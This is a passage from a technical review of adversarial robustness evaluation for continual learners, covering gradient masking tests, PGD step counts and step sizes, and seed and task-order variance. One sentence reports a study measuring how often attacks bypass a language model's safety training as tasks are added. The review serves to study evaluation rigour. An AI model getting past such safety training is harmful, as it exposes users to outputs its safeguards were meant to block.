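| ER + LBGAT | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.88 | −0.04 | 0.26 | −0.44 | −0.93 |
| ER + SCORE | 1.47 | 2.04 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.74 | −4.72 | −7.09 |
| ER + AT + remedies | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.31 | −0.12 | −2.31 | −2.48 |
| ER + TRADES + remedies | 1.50 | 1.09 | 2.43 | 1.73 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −1.11 | −0.55 |

In the class-incremental setting, no gap exceeds 2.5 points. A larger buffer widened the gap in eight of the fourteen comparisons, narrowed it in five and left it unchanged in one. This is evidence against the idea that small buffers cause PGD to fail, at least in these learners, although their accuracies are so low that there is little room for a large gap.

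Adding the remedies to ER + TRADES widened the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack at both buffer sizes on both datasets, so the improvement looks larger under PGD than it is. On CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, the remedies added 4.5 points under PGD but 2.4 under AutoAttack.

It is also uncertain how much each remedy contributes. With ER + TRADES and 200 stored images on CIFAR-10, calibrating the logits of old and current classes raised class-incremental PGD accuracy from 15.7% to 18.6%. Adding selective replay raised it to 19.8%, which Mi and colleagues attribute to less obfuscation, but this 1.2-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. In the *Supplementary Materials*, selective replay without calibration left class-incremental accuracy about the same, at 15.5%, but raised task-incremental accuracy from 51.3% to 59.5%.

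On Split Tiny ImageNet (ten tasks of 20 classes), the class-incremental accuracies are too low to reveal much:

| Method | Buffer | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER + TRADES | 200 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 0.12 |
| ER + TRADES + remedies | 200 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 0.17 |
| ER + TRADES | 5,120 | 2.39 | 2.21 | 0.18 |
| ER + TRADES + remedies | 5,120 | 3.01 | 2.79 | 0.22 |

In the task-incremental results, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD in 25 of the 28 CIFAR comparisons and all four on Tiny ImageNet. Masking would produce the opposite pattern. AutoAttack may have targeted the logits of all classes instead of only those of the task being tested, which a later section covers. These gaps are therefore not evidence for or against masking.

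### FLAIR and the loss of flatness

Cho and colleagues studied the class-incremental setting only. They built a large set of baselines from three groups of methods:

- Ordinary adversarial training, with no protection against forgetting (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART).
- Adversarial distillation, in which the model from the previous task serves as a teacher for the current one. These methods have the prefix "I-".
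- Existing continual learning methods, modified to train on adversarial images. These have the prefix "R-".

They also reimplemented TABA, an earlier method that blends images from near the decision boundary. Without a buffer, most baselines ended with clean accuracy of about 19% on Split CIFAR-10, roughly what a model would get by recognising only the two newest of the ten classes.

Cho and colleagues measured flatness by comparing each model just after it learned a task with the same model at the end of training. Gradient forgetting is the average distance between the two models' output gradients on that task's test images, and Hessian forgetting is the same measure for curvature. On Split CIFAR-10 without a buffer, PGD-AT scored 1.64 for gradient forgetting and 2.18 for Hessian forgetting, while the best baseline, R-LwF-MC, scored 0.99 and 1.20. Strictly, these scores measure change and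 not flatness, since a gradient can change direction without growing. Plots of the loss around individual images support the flatness claim more directly, showing that R-iCaRL's loss becomes less flat after a new task.

The paper's own method, FLAIR, has two main parts. The first, separated logits, applies the loss for new labels only to the logits of the new classes, so learning a new class no longer directly pushes down the old logits. The second, a distillation loss, keeps the old logits close to the previous model's outputs on the same adversarial images.

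The second part preserves flatness. Computing curvature directly would be expensive, so FLAIR compares how much an attack changes the outputs of the old and new models. For a small perturbation δ, this change is approximately

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ

where ∇f is the slope of the output and H its curvature. If an attack raises one of the old model's logits by 0.3, the new model incurs a penalty unless the same attack changes its own logit by a similar amount. Matching these changes preserves both terms together, but only in the direction of the attack. Without a buffer, it also does so only around images from the new task.

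A version called FLAIR+ adds stronger data augmentation. The ablation on Split CIFAR-10 without a buffer gives these results:

| Separated logits with distillation | Flatness term | Augmentation | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | No | No | 22.55 | 11.07 | 9.23 | 1.84 |
| Yes | No | No | 40.24 | 16.60 | 15.84 | 0.76 |
| No | Yes | No | 41.16 | 17.57 | 16.24 | 1.33 |
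| No | No | Yes | 19.02 | 16.42 | 16.38 | 0.04 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 40.23 | 20.10 | 18.07 | 2.03 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 43.92 | 21.94 | 19.66 | 2.28 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 43.64 | 18.42 | 17.02 | 1.40 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 44.22 | 22.42 | 20.46 | 1.96 |

The second and seventh rows differ only in the flatness term. Adding it reduced gradient forgetting from 0.96 to 0.58 and raised accuracy under both attacks, but the gap between them grew from 0.76 to 1.40 points. With augmentation, the gap barely changed. Preserving flatness evidently makes the learner more robust, but if lost flatness had been interfering with PGD, restoring some of it should have narrowed the gap.

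### Does the ranking change at a matched budget?

The main comparison by Cho and colleagues covers 15 methods with a buffer of 2,000 images. The accuracies below are for Split CIFAR-10, and the last two columns give the gap on two other datasets. Split SVHN divides photographed digits from house numbers into five tasks, with two digit classes in each.

| Method | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap | Gap, CIFAR-100 | Gap, SVHN |
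|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR+ | 33.35 | 30.06 | 3.29 | 3.60 | 4.23 |
| FLAIR | 30.28 | 27.65 | 2.63 | 3.59 | 1.34 |
| R-LUCIR | 29.23 | 26.12 | 3.11 | 1.06 | 5.10 |
| MART | 28.26 | 26.09 | 2.17 | 0.26 | 3.90 |
| I-AdaAD | 27.98 | 27.10 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 5.11 |
| I-RSLAD | 27.29 | 26.17 | 1.12 | 0.32 | 4.98 |
| R-iCaRL | 27.29 | 25.87 | 1.42 | 1.53 | 0.89 |
| I-ARD | 26.99 | 26.12 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 4.74 |
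| TABA | 25.31 | 24.18 | 1.13 | 0.86 | 4.78 |
| PGD-AT | 24.34 | 23.86 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 3.92 |
| R-ER | 24.23 | 23.85 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 3.49 |
| TRADES | 22.99 | 22.03 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 3.83 |
| R-ER-ACE | 20.17 | 19.57 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| R-DER++ | 16.27 | 16.02 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 3.79 |
| R-DER | 16.21 | 16.10 | 0.11 | 1.07 | 3.58 |

FLAIR+ and FLAIR rank first and second under both PGD and AutoAttack on all three datasets, but a few lower-ranked methods change places. On CIFAR-10, seven of the 105 pairs of methods change order. R-LUCIR falls from third under PGD to a tie for fifth under AutoAttack, and MART falls from fourth to seventh. On SVHN, R-iCaRL rises from twelfth to eighth because it loses less than a point while many competing methods lose four or five.

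The class-incremental rankings by Mi and colleagues are even more stable. Across their four combinations of dataset and buffer size, only two of 84 pairs of methods change order, and both pairs are less than 0.2 points apart under either attack.

Kim and Lee provide a third comparison, using four undefended learners on Split CIFAR-100 at 8/255. They report the share of correctly classified images that each attack broke:

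| Method | FGSM (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER-AML | 74.5 | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| ER-ACE | 79.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| iCaRL | 83.6 | 89.1 | 92.8 |
| GDumb | 80.2 | 94.4 | 96.8 |

PGD and AutoAttack rank the four learners identically, but FGSM makes GDumb look more robust than iCaRL.

At a matched budget, switching from PGD to AutoAttack mostly lowers robust accuracy and reorders only methods that were already close. It can also shrink a lead, as on CIFAR-100, where FLAIR's advantage over R-iCaRL falls from 7.3 points under PGD to 5.3 under AutoAttack. All of these class-incremental learners have a much smaller gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy than GEM does.

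### Tests for masked gradients

A small gap doesn't rule out masking, because masked gradients can also weaken three of AutoAttack's four attacks (all but Square Attack). More direct tests exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which found masked gradients in seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, describes several, and counting zero gradients is another:

| Test | Warning sign | Mi and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
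|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box against white-box attack | The black-box attack breaks more images | Ran RayS but did not discuss this comparison | No separate result |
| Very large budget | Accuracy stays well above zero | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random sampling within the budget | It finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Not reported | Not reported |
| Zero gradients at test time | Many images have them | Not reported | Not reported |

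A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, so a well-run white-box attack should do at least as well. In the large-budget test, an attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can replace the image entirely, so any accuracy that remains must come from a failure of the attack. Both research groups ran AutoAttack, which includes the black-box Square Attack, but they report only the combined result. We therefore cannot tell whether Square Attack succeeded on images where the gradient-based attacks had failed.

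The most suspicious result comes from RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label. For ER + TRADES with 200 stored images, Mi and colleagues report that 7.55% of images withstood RayS, while class-incremental accuracy was 15.72% under PGD and 15.53% under AutoAttack. If all three attacks used the same budget and model, both white-box figures were about twice as high as they should have been. But the paper gives neither the budget nor the setting for RayS, and it presents the result as evidence that the remedies help, since they raise the RayS figure to 17.49%. Repeating RayS at 8/255 on the same models would be an easy way to find out whether this learner masks its gradients.

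Mi and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack, which applies the logit calibration while searching for adversarial examples. This made AutoAttack much weaker, leaving class-incremental accuracy at 41.8% instead of 18.4%. They suspect that the search overfits to the calibration. A simpler possibility is that, because the calibration is used in training but absent from the final model, AutoAttack may stop once it has fooled the calibrated version, while the real model is still correct. Under either explanation, the result can't rule out masking.

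Another black-box test is to transfer attacks from a different model, and a continual learner's own earlier versions are a natural source. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists a direct attack outperforming a transferred one as one sign of healthy gradients. Kim and Lee found the reverse for GDumb on CIFAR-100. FGSM examples made with the ninth-stage model fooled the final model on 97.2% of the images it had classified correctly, whereas FGSM on the final model itself succeeded on 80.2%. The first figure covers 90 classes and the second covers all 100, but the extra classes could explain the difference only if they supplied more than 17% of the correctly classified images and FGSM almost always failed on them. For PGD, the figures were 98.0% and 94.4%, close enough that the different test images might account for the gap. Kim and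 Lee attribute successful transfer to the similarity between successive models and to the steeper loss, and do not discuss masking.

Their Split MNIST results also need checking. At a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, AutoAttack broke only 15% to 19% of the correctly classified images for three of the four undefended learners. Goodfellow and colleagues had produced an 89.4% error rate on an undefended digit network using only FGSM and a smaller budget of 0.25. A mistake in the pixel scale, a fault in the attack or masked gradients could each explain AutoAttack's low success rate.

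Running several of these tests on one defence is feasible. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, reports a black-box comparison, a comparison of one-step and iterative attacks, and a large-budget test. A defence that passes them may still mask gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls the usual checks "quite crude tools" and argues for measuring masking directly.

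GEM's collapse under AutoAttack is consistent with gradient masking, but nobody has diagnosed it, and Ru and colleagues did not report any of the tests in the table for GEM. One hypothesis is that training inflated GEM's logits. The defence penalises the size of the cross-entropy gradient, and a model can reduce that gradient by inflating its logits without becoming more robust. GEM also requires that the loss on stored images does not rise, which greater confidence would satisfy. However, all eight methods trained with the same penalty and only GEM collapsed in this way. FGSM also lowered GEM's accuracy by more than 20 points, so GEM's gradients cannot have been zero on every image. Dividing the logits by a constant and rerunning PGD would test the hypothesis, and separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks would show which kind of search found the examples that PGD missed.

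## How many PGD steps are enough?

No fixed number of steps is enough for every model. As a PGD attack takes more steps, robust accuracy usually falls quickly at first and then levels off. Where it levels off depends on the model, the perturbation budget and the step size. In one test of continual learners, most of the fall came within the first 25 steps, but in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, accuracy was still falling after 10 steps. Even when accuracy has leveled off, a different attack or step size might still find new adversarial examples.

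### A sweep from 0 to 200 steps

Krukowski and colleagues used 100-step PGD for the main results in *SHIELD*. They also ran PGD on SHIELD and the undefended HNET with ten step counts, evenly spaced from 0 to 200, on Permuted MNIST, Split CIFAR-100 and Split miniImageNet. On all three benchmarks, the accuracy of both models dropped noticeably within the first 10 to 25 steps and then stabilised.

The sweep's ten settings are evenly spaced from 0 to 200, about 22 steps apart, so its shortest attack took about 22 steps. The sweep can't show whether the fall needed 20 steps or only two, but it suggests that 100 were plenty for these two models at this step size. Ru and colleagues ran the attacks on the baselines and give no step count, so it is unknown whether those attacks used enough steps.

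The curve for any PGD run levels off once the attack has broken all the images it can. Krukowski and colleagues interpret the level part of the curve as resilience to stronger iterative attacks. HNET's curve also levelled off, even though HNET has no defence, which is a reason to doubt that interpretation.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked small classifiers of clothing images with 20 PGD steps of ε/4 and measured the loss after each step, on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The average loss levelled off before the last step, and it did so in much the same way on adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies. A smooth, level loss curve was therefore a poor guide to robustness. The models differed more clearly in how many steps it took before they first misclassified each image. These results come from one small network architecture on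 one simple dataset.

### How far the attack can travel

Step count alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength because it ignores step size. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, five steps from the original image can change each pixel by at most 5/255, so raising the budget to 16/255 would not change the result. Ten steps can reach the 8/255 limit even if one goes the wrong way.

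A random start makes the calculation less simple, because a pixel value may start close to the edge it needs to reach or at the opposite one. The table assumes that the gradient always points the same way and that every starting value within the budget is equally likely:

| Steps of 1/255 | Largest change from the original image | Chance of reaching the right edge from a random start |
|---|---|---|
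| 5 | 5/255 | 31% |
| 8 | 8/255 | 50% |
| 10 | 8/255 | 63% |
| 16 | 8/255 | 100% |

PGD can reach the edge of the ε-ball from the original image only if the number of steps times the step size is at least ε. From the least favourable random start, which is on the opposite edge, the product must be at least 2ε. Real attacks need more than this minimum because gradients change sign along the way.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show what happens when an attack falls short. They attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions in network traffic. PGD always took ten steps, and they averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30:

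| Attack | Largest total change the steps allow | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step size 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6 |
| PGD, step size 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1 |
| PGD, step size 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4 |
| FGSM | full budget | 71.3 |
| PGD, step size 0.05 | full budget | 67.9 |
| PGD, step size 0.10 | full budget | 67.4 |

PGD was weaker than FGSM until its steps were long enough to cover the largest perturbation budget. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the projection and consider the effect specific to normalised tabular data. However, they count ten steps of 0.01 as 0.30, when the total is 0.10. A simpler explanation is that the steps were too short to cover the budget, and this would apply equally to images.

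### Settings in recent papers

The papers below differ widely in how far their attacks can travel. "Travel" is the number of steps times the step size, as a multiple of the budget:

| Paper and test | Steps | Step size | Budget | Travel | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee, Split CIFAR-100 | 10 | 0.8/255 | 8/255 | 1 | None mentioned |
| Kim and Lee, Split MNIST | 40 | 0.0075 | 0.3 | 1 | None mentioned |
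| Mi and colleagues, Split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 20 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 5 | None mentioned |
| *SHIELD*, TinyImageNet | 100 | 4/255 | 2/255 | 200 | None mentioned |
| *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, training attack | K | ε/K | ε (ℓ2) | 1 | None (fixed start) |
| Ru and colleagues (2024), Split CIFAR-100 | Not given | 1/255 or 4/255 | 4/255 or 1/255 | Unknown | None mentioned |

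Cho and colleagues also use 20 steps at 8/255. Mi and colleagues use the same proportions as Durgule, with 20 steps that are each a quarter of the budget. A pixel that starts at its original value could reach the limit of the budget even if 8 of those 20 steps went the wrong way.

Kim and Lee set the step size to the perturbation budget divided by the number of steps, and Rajhans and Khawarev recommend the same rule. Under this rule, a pixel reaches the limit of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, a single reversal leaves the pixel's total change at 6.4/255. Adding steps doesn't help, because each step becomes shorter.

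Kim and Lee's results on Split MNIST suggest that PGD could not move far enough from the original images. When they attacked the final models directly, PGD succeeded on more images than FGSM for only one of four learners, ER-AML (14.8% against 14.1%). It tied with FGSM on iCaRL and was slightly weaker on GDumb and ER-ACE. On Split CIFAR-100, some of AutoAttack's lead over PGD may also come from PGD's short steps rather than AutoAttack's wider range of searches. Repeating PGD with steps of 2/255 would show how much.

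The training attack in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* follows the same rule, but it alters the numerical representation of a text and limits the ℓ2 norm of the change. The attack reaches the full distance ε from its starting point only if it moves in a straight line. If it turned by a right angle halfway, it would end 0.71ε away. It always starts from the unaltered text, so restarts would repeat the same run.

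### Steps larger than the budget

SHIELD's test on TinyImageNet is at the other extreme, with a step size of twice the budget. A pixel value can then cross its whole allowed range in one step. If its original value is 100 and the budget is 2, it lands on either 98 or 102 after every step with a non-zero gradient, and never on 99 or 101. PGD becomes a chain of full-size jumps, each guided by the gradient at the last landing point. More steps let it try more combinations of upper and lower limits, but it cannot make small corrections. (With a step of 3 it could, since a value at 102 would move back to 99.)

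Jumps of this size do little harm if the loss is nearly linear, because the strongest perturbation then lies at the limits of the budget. On TinyImageNet, PGD with these settings came within about a point of AutoAttack for both SHIELD and HNET. The risk is greater for a learner trained with FGSM. After catastrophic overfitting, many adversarial examples lie well inside the budget, and an attack that only tries perturbations at the limits could miss them no matter how many steps it takes.

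### Levelling off at the wrong value

Croce and Hein tested whether a very long attack can make up for a badly chosen step size. They ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on four adversarially trained models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images for each. They tried seven step sizes: 2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100. For most step sizes, the loss stopped rising after a few steps. With extremely small steps, it rose for longer but did not end up higher.

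Croce and Hein compared these runs with Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, at budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every budget and almost always a lower robust accuracy. They conclude that judging an attack by its number of steps is misleading.

The curved loss from the section on FGSM and PGD, δ − 5δ² with a budget of 0.2, shows how this can happen. The model misclassifies the input only when δ is between about 0.055 and 0.145. Starting from zero, PGD without momentum gives these results, judged by where the attack ends:

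| Step size | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Correct | Correct | Misclassified | Misclassified |
| 0.05 | Misclassified | Misclassified | Misclassified | Misclassified |
| 0.08 | Misclassified | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 0.2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

With a step size of 0.005, the result is the same after 10 steps as after 5 because the attack has not yet reached the adversarial examples, though this could be mistaken for convergence. With a step size of 0.2, the attack jumps over them however many steps it takes. With a step size of 0.08, it alternates between 0.08, where the model is wrong, and 0.16, where the model is right, so an attack that checks only its final point would succeed after an odd number of steps and fail after an even number. Counting a success at any step avoids this problem and guarantees that robust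 accuracy cannot rise as a run gets longer.

Accuracy can be much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, even when PGD runs for many steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a fast training method and tests it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy was 51.3% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

### Checking for convergence

A convergence check looks for settings that would lower the accuracy further. With the budget and norm fixed, it could go like this:

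1. Run PGD from a random start with a moderate step size, such as ε/4, and record robust accuracy after every step. Twenty steps are a reasonable beginning.
2. Double the number of steps until doubling breaks almost no further images. On 1,000 test images, a fall of 0.1 points is a single image.
3. Repeat with a smaller and a larger step size, such as ε/10 and ε. Give the smaller one enough steps to cross the whole range, which takes at least 20 steps for ε/10.
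4. Add restarts from new random points.
5. Count an image as robust only if it survived every step of every run, and report the curve for each step size along with this combined figure.

With a fixed step size, one long run also gives the results for every smaller number of steps, because the first 20 steps of a 200-step attack are the same as a 20-step attack from the same start. Auto-PGD needs a separate run for each number of steps, because its step-size schedule depends on the total. With a larger total, its loss rises more slowly but ends higher.

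*MemLoss* (2025), a paper on reusing adversarial examples in training, reports part of such a check for a CIFAR-10 model at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD was 52.2% with 40 steps, and adding steps or restarts lowered it only slightly. The paper presents this as a test for gradient masking, but accuracy can change just as little when gradients are masked. If the gradient is zero, as it mostly was for the model by Atzmon and colleagues, changing the number of steps makes no difference. Only a different loss or an attack that doesn't use gradients can reveal the problem.

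One convergence check at the end of training is not enough to trust a continual learner's backward transfer, because later tasks can change the shape of the loss around earlier images. An attack that converged after the first task may need more steps after the last, and with too few, backward transfer would understate the forgetting. Checking the first task at both stages would catch this, using a small fraction of the compute needed to repeat the full accuracy matrix with longer attacks.

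## How much of a difference between methods is chance?

Two training runs of the same continual learner rarely end with the same robust accuracy, even with the same attack and settings, so a two-point lead over another method can be due to chance. Most papers report an average over several runs with different random seeds (numbers that fix the outcome of every random choice), followed by "±" and a measure of spread. That measure reflects only what changed between the runs, and in this field it often comes from only two or three runs.

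### What the "±" covers

| Source of variation | What differs | Does a "±" over training runs include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Starting weights, batch order, data augmentation | Yes |
| Replay sampling | Which earlier images the buffer keeps | Yes, unless the buffer has its own fixed seed |
| Task order and class split | Which classes form a task, and when they arrive | Only if each run draws a new order or split |
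| Attack's random start | Where within the budget the search begins | Usually, but mixed with the effect of training |
| Test images | Which images represent each class | No, because every run uses the same ones |

Ru and colleagues average five runs with different seeds. Their class splits and pixel scramblings are random, but they don't say whether they drew new ones for each seed. Their graphs show standard deviations as error bars, but their tables of final accuracies omit them. The tables in *SHIELD* copy those accuracies, so they give a "±" for the new method but not for the baselines.

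Mi and colleagues use three seeds for the CIFAR benchmarks and two for Tiny ImageNet. They call their "±" a standard deviation in one place and a standard error in another. A standard error describes the uncertainty of the average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the printed figures are standard errors, the standard deviation across the three CIFAR runs is about 1.7 times the printed figure.

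### Average over seeds, but not over restarts

Restarting an attack and retraining a model both produce repeated results, but they need opposite treatment. Restarts are extra attempts by one attacker on one model, and the attacker needs only one success per image. Suppose three restarts on five images turn out like this:

| Image | Restart 1 | Restart 2 | Restart 3 | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
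| A | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| C | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| D | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| E | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The attacker has found adversarial examples for four of the five images, so accuracy across the three restarts combined is 20%. Averaging the restarts gives 60%, and so does reporting the lowest of the three accuracies. The standard deviation across restarts is zero, so "60 ± 0" would look precise while being 40 points too high. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, averaging would have hidden the drop of almost three points that 20 restarts produced.

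Each training seed produces a different model, and anyone who uses the method will end up with one of them. Counting an image as broken because an attack succeeded on any of five models would mix failures from different models, so the result would not measure the robustness of any one of them. The right order is to combine the restarts image by image for each model, and then average the resulting accuracies over the models.

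### What two seeds can show

The usual 95% interval for an average of n runs is

average ± t · s / √n

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is a multiplier that grows quickly when there are few runs. (If someone repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average, provided the results are roughly normally distributed.) With s = 3.08 the intervals are:

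| Runs | t | Interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±27.7 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ±7.7 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±3.8 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±2.2 |

In *SHIELD*, Krukowski and colleagues used five seeds for most tests, but only two for AutoAttack, because it takes a lot of compute, and one for TinyImageNet and some ablations. On Split miniImageNet, SHIELD with mixup scored 57.9 ± 3.08 under AutoAttack. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 86%, which includes DGP's 32.1%.

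SHIELD's 26-point lead under AutoAttack is still unlikely to be luck. Two runs are too few to establish it alone, but SHIELD also led by almost 25 points under PGD, with five seeds on the same benchmark. Its PGD score was 58.47 ± 1.9, which gives a confidence interval of ±2.4 points.

The calculation assumes that 3.08 is a sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. If Krukowski and colleagues divided by n, the interval would be ±39 points. Another result in their supplement suggests they used n − 1. A single-seed model with the same mixup schedule scored 60.08%. If this was one of the two runs, the other must have scored 55.72%, and the sample standard deviation of those two numbers is 3.08. (Oddly, 55.72% is also the printed score of a model with a different mixup schedule. Either this is a coincidence or the average mixes two schedules.)

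Two runs can also make a method look more stable than it is. On Permuted MNIST, SHIELD with mixup scored 80.08 ± 0.01% under AutoAttack over two runs, but a further single-seed run, apparently with the same settings, scored 80.53%. Adding that run would raise the standard deviation from 0.01 to about 0.26. If scores are normally distributed, the sample standard deviation from two runs is a tenth of the true value or less about 8% of the time.

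Three runs are enough for some comparisons and not for others. These are the class-incremental PGD accuracies that Mi and colleagues report for Split CIFAR-10 with 5,120 stored images. The last column treats each "±" as a standard deviation:

| Method | Without remedies (%) | With remedies (%) | Gain and 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER + AT | 27.28 ± 0.56 | 31.31 ± 0.07 | 4.0 ± 1.4 |
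| ER + TRADES | 16.30 ± 0.44 | 23.07 ± 6.10 | 6.8 ± 15 |

The larger gain is less certain and could be zero, while the gain for ER + AT would be clear even if the printed figures were standard errors.

### Sampling error from the test images

If a model is correct on half of n test images under attack, the 95% interval from image sampling alone is about ±1.96 × √(0.25/n). That is ±3.1 points for 1,000 images and ±1.0 for 10,000. On Split CIFAR-100, each task has 1,000 test images, so a single entry in the accuracy matrix is about three times as uncertain as the average over all ten tasks. More training seeds don't reduce this error, because every model is tested on the same images.

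Sampling error matters less when two methods are tested on the same images. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, method A classifies 520 correctly under attack and method B 500. Treating the results as independent gives a difference of 2 ± 4.4 points. But if the methods disagree on only 40 images, with A right on 30 of them and B on 10, the interval narrows to 2 ± 1.2 points. Calculating the narrower interval requires both methods' results on each image, not just the averages in a table.

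Testing more seeds on fewer images can be sensible. The compute needed to run AutoAttack on two models with the full test set is enough to attack five models with two fifths of the images. The interval from image sampling becomes 1.6 times as wide, but if the spread between seeds is like SHIELD's on Split miniImageNet, the interval from training variation falls from ±28 points with two seeds to about ±4 with five.

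### How far task order moves the results

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, tested how well a few random class orders represent all the possible ones. Dividing 100 classes into ten tasks of ten allows about 10⁹² different sequences, so they used only six CIFAR-100 classes in three tasks, which allows 90, and tried them all. They then compared the full range of clean accuracy with the range from three seeds that papers in the field often use (0, 42 and 1993):

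| Method | All 90 sequences (%) | Three usual seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.5 to 39.0 | 26.2 to 27.5 |
| DER | 16.8 to 45.5 | 24.2 to 34.2 |
| iCaRL | 36.3 to 53.3 | 43.0 to 43.0 |

EWC's accuracy can vary by more than 26 points, but over the three seeds it looks stable to within about a point. From these seeds, a reader would also wrongly conclude that EWC has a better worst case than DER. The usual formula for standard deviation understates the variation further, because it divides by n, which makes the result from three sequences 18% too small.

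Lai and colleagues propose testing one easy sequence, one hard one and one random one, judging difficulty by how similar the class names are in meaning. Sequences tend to be harder when similar classes share a task and successive tasks have little in common. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) likewise reports that learning without forgetting, a method that preserves the old model's outputs, forgot markedly more on CIFAR-100 when similar classes were grouped into the same task. Deliberately chosen extremes help show a method's range, but they are not a random sample, so their standard deviation should not be used in the interval formula above.

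Other recent studies also find that task order has large effects on clean data. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) tested 50 random task sequences in each of several domains, and final performance varied by 2% to 22%, depending on the method and domain. On *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a biomedical benchmark that used eight orders, GEM's average performance was close to that of the best continual learning methods, but its performance varied more from order to order.

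Part of the apparent effect of task order is training noise. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separated order from noise by training four methods to predict where road users would go next, on all 24 orders of four tasks, three times each. Order explained 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on newly learned tasks. Almost all of this came from which task was first, because the models could not learn the smallest task from scratch. Among the 18 orders that did not begin with that task, order explained only 19% to 40% of the variation, and differences between repeated runs explained 26% to 51%.

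Two of their task orders differed only in the last two tasks, yet the ranking of the four methods by error on newly learned tasks was exactly reversed between them, mostly because of luck on the first task, before the orders had diverged. Average error after the last task was more reliable. On one of the two error measures, the best method's lead exceeded the run-to-run standard deviation in 17 of the 24 orders. This is a reason to trust average robust accuracy more than backward transfer when there are few runs, although nobody has repeated the experiment under attack.

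There is much less evidence on how task order affects results under attack, and both examples involve language models. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* reports consistent trends under PGD for a second order of its six tasks, but six tasks have 720 possible orders. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measures how often attacks get past a model's safety training after it has learned four tasks. Moving one task from last place to second raised the attack success rate from 7.8% to 15.5% for a baseline that selects training examples at random, and lowered it from 15.5% to 12.8% for EWC. The two baselines swapped ranks, but the proposed method stayed near 1% in both orders and kept its large lead. None of this work measures how much task order matters for image classifiers under AutoAttack.

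### Comparing methods on the same seeds and orders

If some orders are hard for every method, comparing methods order by order removes much of the noise. Take two invented methods and five task orders, with robust accuracy in per cent:

| Task order | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | 35 | 32 | 3 |
| 3 | 48 | 47 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| 5 | 45 | 43 | 2 |
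| Average | 40 | 38 | 2 |

An analysis that ignores the pairing gives a difference of 2 ± 11 points, since both methods vary widely from order to order. The differences themselves hardly vary, and the interval calculated from them is 2 ± 0.9. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, gives the general formula, where X and Y are the two methods' accuracies:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

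Pairing helps when the covariance is positive, meaning both methods tend to do well on the same runs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found that without this correlation, shared seeds are no better than independent ones. Using the same seed number is not enough to create the correlation, because two codebases may turn seed 1 into different class splits, and two architectures can't share the same starting weights. Fixing the task order, class split and test images explicitly is safer.

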